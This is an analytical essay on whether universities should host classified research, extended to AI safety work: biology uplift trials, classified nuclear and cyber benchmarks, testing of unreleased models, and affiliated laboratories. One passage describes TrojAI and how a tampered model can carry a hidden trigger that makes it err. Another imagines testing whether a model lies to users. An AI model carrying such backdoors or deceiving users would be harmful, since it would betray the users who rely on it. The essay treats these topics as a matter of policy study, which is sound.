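Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, revived Terman's argument in 1985 when he asked Donald Kennedy, Stanford's president, whether the university's ban itself violated academic freedom (Cowen, 1985, *Is academic freedom hurt by secret research?*). Kennedy replied that the freedom of the whole university mattered more. He argued that if secret projects returned, some professors would have knowledge they could not discuss with colleagues or use in teaching, and their graduate students could not discuss their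 theses with other students. He also warned that even if secrecy returned on a small scale, nobody could know how far it would spread.

Kennedy's warning about spread is speculative. Michigan relaxed its rules in 1987 and had almost no classified research in the years that followed. His other point is stronger, because a classified project can close part of a shared building to colleagues who did not choose it, and a professor's academic freedom does not ordinarily include the right to do that. The ban also does not restrict her choice of subject, since she can study radar or cryptography on campus as long as she can publish.

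A campus ban still restricts professors who are allowed to do classified research elsewhere. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency who had been visiting campuses, told a briefing that the wish to take classified contracts was fairly widespread. Cowen writes that some of the scientists who wanted these contracts wanted to meet what they saw as a national need without leaving campus. Permission to do the work elsewhere may be of little use to a professor with a heavy teaching load and no secure laboratory nearby.

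### Public service and emergencies

Chan and colleagues considered public service the only good reason for MIT to do classified research. Money, career advancement, access to the best technology and a professor's own patriotism did not qualify, because people could satisfy those aims in other ways. The committee then set out the case for allowing it on campus:

- MIT has expertise that could help with national security problems and policy.
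- Its discoveries would reach American companies, including defense contractors, more quickly.
- The government would get technical judgments from professors as well as from Lincoln's staff.
- More professors would be ready to do classified research in an emergency.

The committee had "no question" that more professors and students would take part if the work were on campus. It still decided to keep the work off campus because it thought the damage to open research would hurt national security more than lower participation would. It quoted a federal commission's warning that weak American research and education were a greater threat than any conventional war. The quotation is weak support for the decision, because someone could share the commission's worry and still think that a few classified projects would do little harm.

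The hardest argument for defenders of a ban to answer is that people are more useful in an emergency if they already know the classified background, which may take years of work to learn. The committee proposed an emergency exception, but it did not cover research. Even ordinary public service can require access to secrets. One open National Research Council study of the nuclear test ban treaty needed reviewers who could read classified material. The committee also proposed helping professors keep clearances and do classified work off campus. This would keep some experts ready, though probably fewer than research on campus would.

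Some people with close ties to the military also oppose secret research on campus. Shankar Sastry, who once led a division of DARPA and later chaired an engineering department at Berkeley, said in an article in the PSU Vanguard, a student newspaper, that professors and students should work on national security. But he thought barriers on campus get in the way of discovery.

### The charge of hypocrisy

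Terman also accused other universities of hypocrisy. He said Harvard had publicly banned classified research but generally ignored it when professors did it as consultants or through arrangements with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said. The charge fits many universities today. Roberts compared policies and found that Chicago and Berkeley banned classified research on campus but allowed it at national laboratories. He called such provisions an "escape valve".

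How much the charge of hypocrisy matters depends on why the university has a ban. If secret weapons research is wrong, it is just as wrong off campus, and a university that manages a laboratory for it cannot claim moral superiority. If the aim is to protect students and keep buildings open, doing the work elsewhere is sensible and not hypocritical.

Stanford professors defended consulting in roughly this way in a response on the website of the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. They wrote that some of them advise the government on classified matters, but that university rules and campus culture keep this separate from their work at Stanford. They added that the faculty disagree about how much of this advising is compatible with a professor's main loyalty to the university.

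The separation can never be complete, because a consultant comes back to campus with knowledge she cannot share, which is what Kennedy objected to. She may steer a student away from an idea because she knows from secret work that it fails, and be unable to explain why. A university that fully applied Kennedy's argument would have to restrict consulting too, and few professors would accept that.

### The call to bring classified research back to Stanford

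The Stanford Review's *Reinstate Classified Research at Stanford* repeats Terman's argument on behalf of a professor who chooses classified work "because he or she is a patriot". It also makes the economic case that technology companies and the military work together badly because startups want to grow quickly and the Pentagon is slow. Stanford could connect them through long research grants, and some of the research could grow into new defense companies.

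The article also accuses Stanford of a double standard for hiding the sources of some foreign money while insisting on openness in research for the U.S. government. If this is true, the criticism is fair, but it is a reason to name the donors rather than to add secret research, which would only give Stanford a second kind of secrecy.

The Stanford Review concedes that classified projects could attract foreign spies and would limit the exchange of ideas to some extent. It answers that closed laboratories would protect the most sensitive work, and that academic freedom depends on American military strength. Military strength may well require secret research, but that doesn't show that the research must happen at Stanford when the same professors can do it elsewhere. The economic case has also weakened since the article complained that technology companies were shunning government work. In 2025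 the Pentagon gave four AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The article has not changed the policy. In May 2025, after another Stanford Review article, Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) repeated that the university "does not conduct classified or secret research".

### A dangerous result from open research

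These arguments all concern research that someone outside the university wants to keep secret, and they are harder to apply when the result itself is dangerous. Suppose a computer scientist, using her university's money and an AI model anyone can download, finds a cheap way to make many models help with cyberattacks. No contract limits what she can publish, so her university's openness rule leaves the decision to her.

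The educational argument against secret research applies only weakly when a professor keeps her own discovery to herself, because nobody needs a clearance and no foreign student has to leave the laboratory. It would apply more strongly if one of her students had made the discovery, because a missing chapter can damage a thesis whether the professor or an agency removes it.

The argument from science still favors publication, because if she chose to withhold the method, it would be just as hidden as under a government order. By the standard of Chan and colleagues, a paper that announces the result but omits the method is not science. She could partly meet this objection by giving the method privately to a few independent groups who can test it, though the groups she chose might miss something that someone outside them would have noticed.

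The worry about sponsors does not apply, since no sponsor is steering the researcher. The moral argument usually made against secret military research now gives her a reason for secrecy. If researchers are responsible for the foreseeable uses of their work, she is responsible for the attacks her paper would make easier. She also has to consider the attacks that defenders would fail to stop because they didn't know about the method. Much depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. If companies can repair their models in a few weeks, she can tell them first and publish afterward. A short delay may not help much with copies that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

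Academic freedom protects her decision to publish and probably also her decision to wait. It is mainly an argument against forcing her to do either. The government has tried this with cryptography. Paul Gray, a former president of MIT, recalled in *Security versus Openness*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that officials came very close in the late 1970s to classifying MIT research on two-key cryptography. The method lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. It could help foreign governments hide their messages from American intelligence, but it also became a basis of secure online banking and shopping.

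At about the same time, the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device from a university. The Invention Secrecy Act allows such orders on patent applications, even when the inventor used no government money. According to Cowen, the agencies withdrew the order after Werner Baum, then chancellor of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, resisted it. Baum later helped develop a system in which authors could voluntarily submit sensitive cryptography papers for review.

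The cryptography cases are good evidence that officials can misjudge what needs to be secret, but they do not show that publishing is always safe. Cryptography is a favorable case for publication because the results helped many people protect themselves. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous, by contrast, would help attackers immediately, while a vaccine could take months or years to develop.

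Defenders of open research usually want the government to justify any restriction. After the September 11 attacks, the AAUP said officials should have to show that a threat is real, that the proposed measure would deal with it, and that a milder measure would not. A professor could apply the same tests before holding back a result, but she may find this hard to do alone, because the people who know most about what attackers can already do often have security clearances and cannot tell her.

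## Which AI safety work is secret and which of it a campus could host

A professor may choose to withhold her own dangerous result, while other secrets in AI safety research belong to companies or the government. A typical openness rule lets the professor decide whether to publish, allows many agreements with companies after some negotiation, and excludes nearly all classified work.

### A biology trial and what it published

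Some researchers run hazardous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The participants received goals and equipment but no instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.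 The scientists who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

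So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since. Beginners may also get more from AI when the work needs no manual skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts.

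Active Site, a nonprofit and not a university, ran the trial. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists its funders as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. One of the trial's senior authors described running it in a piece for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is finding skilled staff, not money.

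The researchers had little need for secrecy because they had made the experiment fairly safe. They used harmless materials, including a virus that does not cause disease, and separated the tasks so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous. The paper describes the tasks and the scoring in detail, and the statistical plan and analysis code are public. Hong and colleagues do not say they withheld anything, but they do not list the participants' conversations with the models among the available data. The reason could be privacy or safety.

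An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the paper and authorized publication. Two of the funders had representatives on the board, which could be a problem under a university's rules.

Later trials may require more secrecy. METR's author wants studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, and expects them to need stricter oversight than a trial with beginners. For biology tests in general, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that companies publish the type of test and one sample question, with details such as the name of the virus removed. It recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. The AAUP takes the opposite position, putting the burden of proof on officials who want a restriction.

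### RAND's framework for deciding what to publish

A researcher who is unsure whether to publish could follow a procedure from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, developed it for RAND's own center on biological threats. They cite al-Qaeda's anthrax program, which drew its methods from papers in leading scientific journals, as a reason for caution. The procedure follows a project from start to finish:

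1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher answers up to ten questions about what dangerous information the project might produce, who could misuse it and what benefits it might have. This usually takes less than half an hour.
2. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the midpoint, she answers 16 more detailed questions. Some ask her to rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5.
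3. The center's leaders combine the two ratings in a grid, which puts the project into one of four risk groups.
4. When the project ends, she answers both sets of questions again before publishing, in case the work has produced a hazard that nobody expected.

The risk group is the main guide to what happens next, although the leaders also weigh the benefits:

| Risk group | What the researchers should do |
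|---|---|
| Low | Carry on without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as the methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group.

The grid is weakest for unlikely disasters because it gives a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same likelihood score. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and advise extra care with such cases. Researchers also rate their own projects. The center's leaders check the ratings and can bring in independent reviewers, but the center makes the final decision.

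Outside reviewers might also disagree with each other. At a meeting that the National Academies reported on, the biosecurity specialist James Diggans said reviewers' opinions about what to withhold ranged widely. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors removed material until every reviewer was satisfied. RAND's scores may help people see where they disagree, but each score is a judgment.

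Starting early is the most useful part of the procedure. Michael Imperiale, a virologist whom the National Academies also quote, argued that publication is far too late to decide what to withhold. By then the information exists, and researchers who dislike one journal's restrictions can try another. A researcher who considers the hazard at the proposal stage can still choose safer materials, as Hong and colleagues did.

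### Secrets about unreleased models

Outsiders who test a model before its release usually have to accept some secrecy. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

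Much of this secrecy ends when the model is released. According to METR's author, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A university that tolerates a 90-day publication delay could therefore accept many of these secrets. But an eight-week trial cannot finish in such a short window. Four new frontier models (the most advanced ones) came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial.

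Other company secrets, such as details of the training data or how a safety filter works, can last for years. But researchers can work closely with companies and still publish their findings. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the Hong trial, and a result was published six months after the last session.

### Classified tests of nuclear knowledge and other risks

Some tests need secret information because nobody can grade the answers without it. A company may be able to get its model to describe a nuclear weapon, but its staff may not know whether the description is accurate.

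In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists checked whether people could use the model for harmful purposes such as developing weapons. They later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

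Anthropic announced the tests but did not disclose the findings, which it planned to share with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own tests. In October 2024, President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to test the safety of AI in classified settings.

The Trump administration has continued this kind of testing and extended it to more companies. The AI Safety Institute is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests in classified settings. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI's work with companies focuses on risks from hacking, biology and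 chemical weapons.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for companies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work.

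The benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring and comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which presumably include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it after consulting other officials. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

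The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order creates no similar benchmark for biological or nuclear weapons, or for whether a model deceives its users. It does not stop professors from writing their own hacking tests and publishing the results. It also directs the White House budget office to look for federal grant money that could support AI tools for detecting software flaws, which universities can develop openly.

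Under the voluntary framework, a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models, so a company can decline to take part, though it may not feel entirely free to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

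The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The order does not exclude universities, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that officials have published no criteria for choosing partners. A university that became a partner would probably have to accept confidentiality terms, and would then face much the same questions as one that tests an unreleased model for a company.

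### Less public testing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including evaluations in September 2025 and May 2026 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop. Gizmodo, citing the Journal, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws.

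Some government testing remains more open. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, introduced a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The order required the benchmark to be classified but did not require secrecy for the voluntary framework, which the White House has kept secret anyway. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the testing but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official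 says*).

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 3 that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for information about the framework. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that almost nobody knew what was in the framework. On October 9 there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model, and public reports give no sign that this had changed by early December.

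### Five projects under a strict openness rule

Suppose a university has a strict openness rule, modeled mainly on Stanford's, with four clauses:

- Publication: a sponsor cannot forbid or approve publication, or delay it by more than 90 days. It can ask the authors to remove confidential information that it supplied.
- Disclosure: the university can reveal that a contract exists, who the sponsor is and what the research is about.
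- Participation: a sponsor cannot exclude people by nationality or require a security clearance, and everyone on the team can take part in all the important intellectual work.
- Theses: no thesis can depend on secret material.

Five imagined AI safety projects fare very differently under this rule:

| Project | Clauses it breaks | Would a different contract solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | None | No change needed |
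| Biology trial with some details withheld | Publication, if funders help approve the paper | Yes, for the funders' role |
| Tests of an unreleased model | Depends on the agreement | Usually |
| Questions about nuclear weapons | Publication, participation and theses | No |
| Questions for the classified benchmark | Publication, participation and theses | Only by making it an open project |

### Alignment theory

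A professor and two doctoral students study when an AI system that pursues a goal will let people shut it down. They have a federal research grant and test their ideas on models anyone can download. They can publish everything, name their sponsor and include whomever they like, so the project meets all four clauses.

A different sponsor could still set conditions that conflict with the university's rules. If an AI company paid for the work and wanted to approve the paper, the university would have to get that term removed. If the Pentagon paid and asked the professor to drop a student because of his nationality, the request would break the participation clause.

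The classified programs of 2024 and 2026 mostly concern weapons and hacking, so they give the government little reason to classify this kind of theory. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

### A biology trial with some details withheld

Suppose a university repeats the Hong trial with newer models, and the researchers plan to publish the results without the prompts that helped the beginners most. Leaving them out breaks no clause, because the researchers chose to do it and no sponsor required it.

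The funders' role could violate the publication clause. Hong and colleagues say that their funders had no authority over the study's design or implementation, but the funders had seats on the advisory board, which a strict university could still treat as sponsor approval. The university could solve this by keeping funders off the board or making the board's opinion purely advisory.

RAND's leaders can stop a researcher from releasing results. If a university adopted RAND's procedure and gave a dean that power, professors would lose the freedom to publish, which openness rules are meant to protect, even though no sponsor would be involved. The procedure would fit a university better if the professor made the final decision.

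If a team withholds details, a doctoral student could still write a thesis on the success rates, but probably not one whose main contribution was the secret prompts. The withheld details might fall outside the export-control exemption for fundamental research, so the university might need a license before a foreign member of the team could see them. A new contract would not solve this problem, but using safer materials might, by leaving the team nothing to withhold.

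### Tests of an unreleased model

A company offers a computer science group three weeks with an unreleased model. The group wants to know whether the model will lie to its users. The company's draft agreement forbids the group from mentioning the test, lets the company approve the paper, and limits access to two named professors.

This draft breaks all four clauses if a student on the project needs the results for her thesis. The university could ask for these changes:

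- The group can name the company and describe the general subject of the research from the start.
- It keeps the model's technical details and release date secret until the release, or for 90 days if that comes sooner.
- The company can remove confidential information that it supplied, but it cannot change or block the findings.
- Every member of the team gets access to the model.

The changes would satisfy the rule, and many companies could probably accept most of them. The 90-day limit is the hardest to agree on. If the company postpones or cancels the release, it might have to let the group publish findings about an unannounced product. The group could instead agree to test only models with a firm release date, or wait and test the public version.

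Some tests also require examining the model's internal workings. If only one professor can do this and the other researchers have to trust her account, they cannot take part in all the important work. The participation clause would allow this arrangement only if the secret details were peripheral to the research. Companies have little time before a release, so a university that wants these projects should negotiate a standard agreement in advance.

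### Questions about nuclear weapons

A physics group that wants to test whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon would need to write questions and have correct answers to compare with the model's. Many of those answers are Restricted Data, which is secret by law no matter who produces it, so the group would need clearances and a secure place to work.

The project breaks the publication, participation and thesis clauses. It might meet the disclosure clause, since Anthropic and the NNSA disclosed that their tests existed. A different contract would not solve the problem, because no sponsor can waive the law.

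The group could instead count how often models refuse questions about nuclear weapons, without checking whether the answers are right. But a model that did not refuse might produce Restricted Data, and without clearances the group might not be able to tell. A safer project would test whether safety filters wrongly block ordinary questions about reactors or nuclear medicine. METR's author expects such mistakes to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

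### Questions for the classified benchmark

Finally, suppose the NSA asks a computer security professor to write hacking tasks for its benchmark. If she works under a classified contract, she cannot publish the tasks, her students cannot use them in theses, and only people with clearances can help. These restrictions break the same three clauses as the nuclear project. The NSA might also ask her to keep its involvement secret, which would break the disclosure clause.

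The professor has more room to change this project, because hacking has no equivalent of Restricted Data. She could write the tasks under an ordinary grant without using classified information, publish them all and let the NSA use whichever it wants. The university could then host the work, and the NSA's use of the tasks would not affect her right to publish them.

The NSA may not want the test made public, because developers could then train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would mean less. The professor could publish her methods and a few examples but keep the other tasks private, as people who build benchmarks often do. Her university could accept this if she made the decision herself, but a contract term requiring it would be a publication restriction.

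Even then, she could not publish the finished benchmark. The government can classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, such as which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. She would need a clearance and a secure room to help choose the final tasks or see how models scored. She could do that part off campus as a private consultant, if her university's consulting rules allow it.

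## Off-campus laboratories and secure sites

Universities that refuse classified research on campus often help their professors do it elsewhere. A computer scientist who wanted to help choose tasks for the government's hacking benchmark could keep her teaching and open research on campus and do the classified part in a separate laboratory or a secure room nearby. MIT manages such a laboratory, and its professors can also borrow rooms at an independent laboratory. The University of Wisconsin–Madison refers its researchers to a secure room in a research park. The University of Michigan plans to build a large computing center, mostly for a nuclear weapons laboratory.

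### Lincoln, Draper and a room in Wisconsin

MIT manages Lincoln Laboratory as an affiliated laboratory, separate from its teaching campus. The laboratory is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Some MIT professors and students take part in its classified and open research. MIT has a security office on its main campus to meet its obligations for the laboratory. Chan and colleagues wanted MIT to manage Lincoln actively so that the laboratory's research would meet MIT's standards of quality and independence.

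The government has also had reasons to want universities to run these laboratories. Rohde explains that during the Cold War, many scientists feared losing their independence if they worked directly for the government, and thought university laboratories were more prestigious. Henry Smyth, a physicist at the Atomic Energy Commission, said these laboratories gave the government "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders".

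MIT divested Draper Laboratory in 1973, but MIT professors can still do secret work there. In 2002 most of Draper's building was unclassified, with small secured areas for classified projects. Several professors went there to read classified documents they needed for research or public service. Draper also supported 50 to 60 MIT graduate students, each with one supervisor from MIT and one from Draper, and gave universities about $2 million a year for research, 85% of it to MIT. Professors can work at the laboratory without making MIT responsible for Draper's missiles, but MIT has no authority over what else happens there.

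Wisconsin's arrangement is much smaller. UW–Madison's policy gives the example of an off-campus secure room in Madison's University Research Park. The outside site handles the contract and pays the university through a subcontract. A federal agency can also borrow a professor under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities lend staff to the government. The university can therefore take part in a few secret projects without building secure rooms or hiring cleared administrators.

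A secure room is enough for reading documents or writing test questions. Running a large AI model on classified data also requires powerful computers that the government has approved for that purpose. A professor who needs such computers will probably have to work at a national laboratory, an agency or a center like Lincoln Laboratory.

### What a professor has to do

The procedure varies by university, but for a professor at MIT or Wisconsin it would go roughly like this:

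1. **Find a sponsor.** A professor cannot apply for a security clearance by herself. An agency or a cleared organization has to need her for a particular contract or advisory role.
2. **Get the clearance.** This can be slow, and because the clearance depends on the role, she may lose it when the role ends.
3. **Arrange a place.** Lincoln is the easiest choice for an MIT professor if its staff are interested in the same subject. If they are not, she can try to show that her research falls within the laboratory's responsibilities, or ask her sponsor to help her get access to Draper.
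4. **Tell the university.** Chan and colleagues wanted the department head and the provost to know at the start. At Wisconsin the procedure depends on whether the research is part of her job. If it is, the vice chancellor must approve it even when she does it off campus. If it is an outside activity, she reports it, and her dean and department check that it does not interfere with her duties.
5. **Divide the project.** Her students' theses can use only the open part. Chan and colleagues also wanted every thesis defense to be open to everyone at MIT.
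6. **Submit papers for review.** The government checks anything that draws on the classified part before she can publish it.

Wisconsin also advises untenured professors to ask their mentoring committees how the university will evaluate research they can't publish. They must also tell their research staff by letter that the staff may be unable to publish their work.

A project is easiest to divide when the open research comes first. Chan and colleagues give the example of a classified project that turns the results of basic research into a working system. Another example is a measurement that requires special equipment in a cleared building. An AI researcher could similarly develop a way of testing models in the open and then apply it to secret tasks at Lincoln. The work is much harder to divide if she has to keep switching between the open and secret parts, because the secret results will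 then shape the open research.

### How restrictions return to campus

Chan and colleagues thought the Pentagon reviews that can result from working with Lincoln Laboratory's staff were inconsistent with MIT's principles. They asked MIT to reconsider how Lincoln's contract applied to joint work with professors. They also suggested a separate fund for basic research that Lincoln's staff and professors could do together on campus without review.

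MIT later found at least one way to do open research with Lincoln Laboratory. In 2019 it started an AI Accelerator with the Air Force, in which professors, Lincoln staff and Air Force personnel work together on fundamental research that they can publish. This solves the problem for research that is open from the start, but a professor who also uses Lincoln's classified results still has to submit her papers for review before publishing them.

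A student whose research is unclassified but close to a secret program may have to let the government review the thesis before publication. Chan and colleagues were willing to accept a prompt review, much like the one a company gets. If reviews took longer, they wanted MIT to close the whole research area to students, and if the government classified any part of a thesis, they wanted no future theses in that area. This would protect later students from losing their work, but it would also let the government's decisions determine what students can study. In AI security, where an open method for finding software flaws may resemble a secret one, the closed area could be large.

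People also carry secrets between Lincoln Laboratory and campus. MIT students take summer jobs at organizations that do classified research, and some Lincoln employees become graduate students for a time. They can't discuss everything they know with their classmates. MIT could prevent this only by telling students where they may work, which would restrict them much more than the secrecy does.

### AI research at affiliated laboratories

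Lincoln and two similar laboratories have published research on AI safety and security, much of it for military or intelligence sponsors.

Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center in Pittsburgh, for the Pentagon. The institute has long helped companies and agencies deal with software flaws, and in 2023 it set up a team to respond to security incidents involving AI systems. In 2024 some of its researchers and staff from OpenAI published a paper on how to measure language models' cybersecurity skills. They argued that factual exam questions are a poor guide to what a model can do in a real operation, and recommended realistic, multi-step tasks instead. The paper is public, although its subject is close to that of the government's classified benchmark.

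Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, in Maryland, has worked on TrojAI, a program to detect hidden triggers in AI models run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder. An attacker who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular signal appears, such as a sticker on a road sign, and then make a mistake the attacker chose. Researchers need many models with these triggers to test detection methods. The laboratory wrote software to make them and released it publicly in 2020.

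Researchers at Lincoln studied whether people can check an AI system's behavior by reading formal specifications, which are precise logical statements of what the system will do. In a 2023 study, participants read the rules for a robot playing capture the flag and judged whether it would always win. Their answers were correct about 45% of the time, whether they saw the rules as formulas or in ordinary language. The result matters for safety because some engineers had hoped such specifications would let people understand and approve a machine's decisions. The Pentagon paid for this research too.

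All three laboratories can evidently publish useful work. But outsiders see only what the laboratories and their sponsors have released, so these examples give little idea of how much secret AI research the laboratories do or how good it is. The published projects did not need to be secret, and professors could have done most of them on campus under an ordinary grant.

### Michigan's computing center with Los Alamos

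More than 50 years after giving up Willow Run, the University of Michigan plans to build a center for Los Alamos in Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from Ann Arbor. The university's *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (2024) announced two adjacent computing centers. One would support Los Alamos's research on "critical national security AI challenges", and the other would support academic research.

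The University of Michigan now calls the project a research computing center and estimates its cost at $1.25 billion. According to the university's FAQ, Los Alamos will have 240,000 square feet for uses that include classified research, and the university's own researchers will have about 50,000 square feet for open research. The World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), which is hostile to the project, says Los Alamos will take about 90% of the computing and power capacity.

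Los Alamos has confirmed that it will use the University of Michigan data center for nuclear weapons research. Asked about this at an open house in January 2026, Patrick Fitch, one of the laboratory's deputy directors, answered, "The short answer is yes". Nukewatch, a campaign group, republished the Michigan student newspaper's report of his reply as *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026). According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), Fitch said the work would include research on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. One of the two planned computers would handle only restricted data for weapons research.

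The university's president, Grasso, and Los Alamos's director stressed in a letter to the local member of Congress, Debbie Dingell, that nobody will make weapons or keep nuclear materials at the center (Grasso, 2026). They added that the research could serve Los Alamos's mission of "providing nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military".

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons with live explosions in 1992, and its laboratories now rely heavily on computer simulations to check that about 3,700 warheads still work. The university describes the center's nuclear research as this kind of maintenance. But in *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* (Epperson, 2026), two physicists said the simulations now also help design new weapons. One of them, Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the amount of classified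 research made the center unusual among partnerships between universities and weapons laboratories.

Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project for Michigan, did not really dispute the point about new weapons. He told Epperson that maintaining old weapons and designing new ones were "a continuum of activities", and that the center's main purpose was to continue Los Alamos's classified work. The university will probably keep its promise not to manufacture weapons, but most critics object to the research.

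### What the university would know

Michigan expects to know much less about Los Alamos's work than it knew about Willow Run's. Rohde points out that a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed Willow Run's contracts and results. MIT's senior officers hold clearances so that they can oversee Lincoln. *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback* (Nissen, 2026) reports that Los Alamos will be a tenant at the new center. A landlord has much less reason than a manager to inspect research, and the university's rules on sponsored research may not apply to a tenant's own projects.

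In one set of public answers, the university assigns most of the building to a federal facility for classified research but also says that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialized federal sites, not in a university setting. These statements conflict unless the university means something unusual by "sensitive".

The financing is also uncertain. According to the university's answers, Los Alamos would contribute $300 million and the state $100 million, while the university would pay $220 million and arrange financing for another $630 million. But Grasso later told Dingell that Los Alamos had not committed any funds, according to *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026). A Los Alamos spokesperson told Giella that any funding would need a separate agreement, and that the classified center was not in its parent agency's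 budget plans for the coming years.

In November, Ceccio said that Los Alamos would not invest capital at the start but would help the university "defray the cost". The World Socialist Web Site reports that Los Alamos would do this by paying rent. If so, the university would need the rent to repay its debt, which would put it in a weak position to object to anything Los Alamos did.

### The case for the center

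Michigan's main argument is that its researchers need more computing power. Its engineers and doctors already use AI to analyze brain tissue during surgery, and the university says this tool has reduced the share of patients with cancer left behind from one in four to one in 25. It also expects larger computers to help with drug discovery, weather forecasting and the electricity grid. These are good reasons to buy a bigger computer, but they don't explain why a nuclear weapons laboratory should have most of the building.

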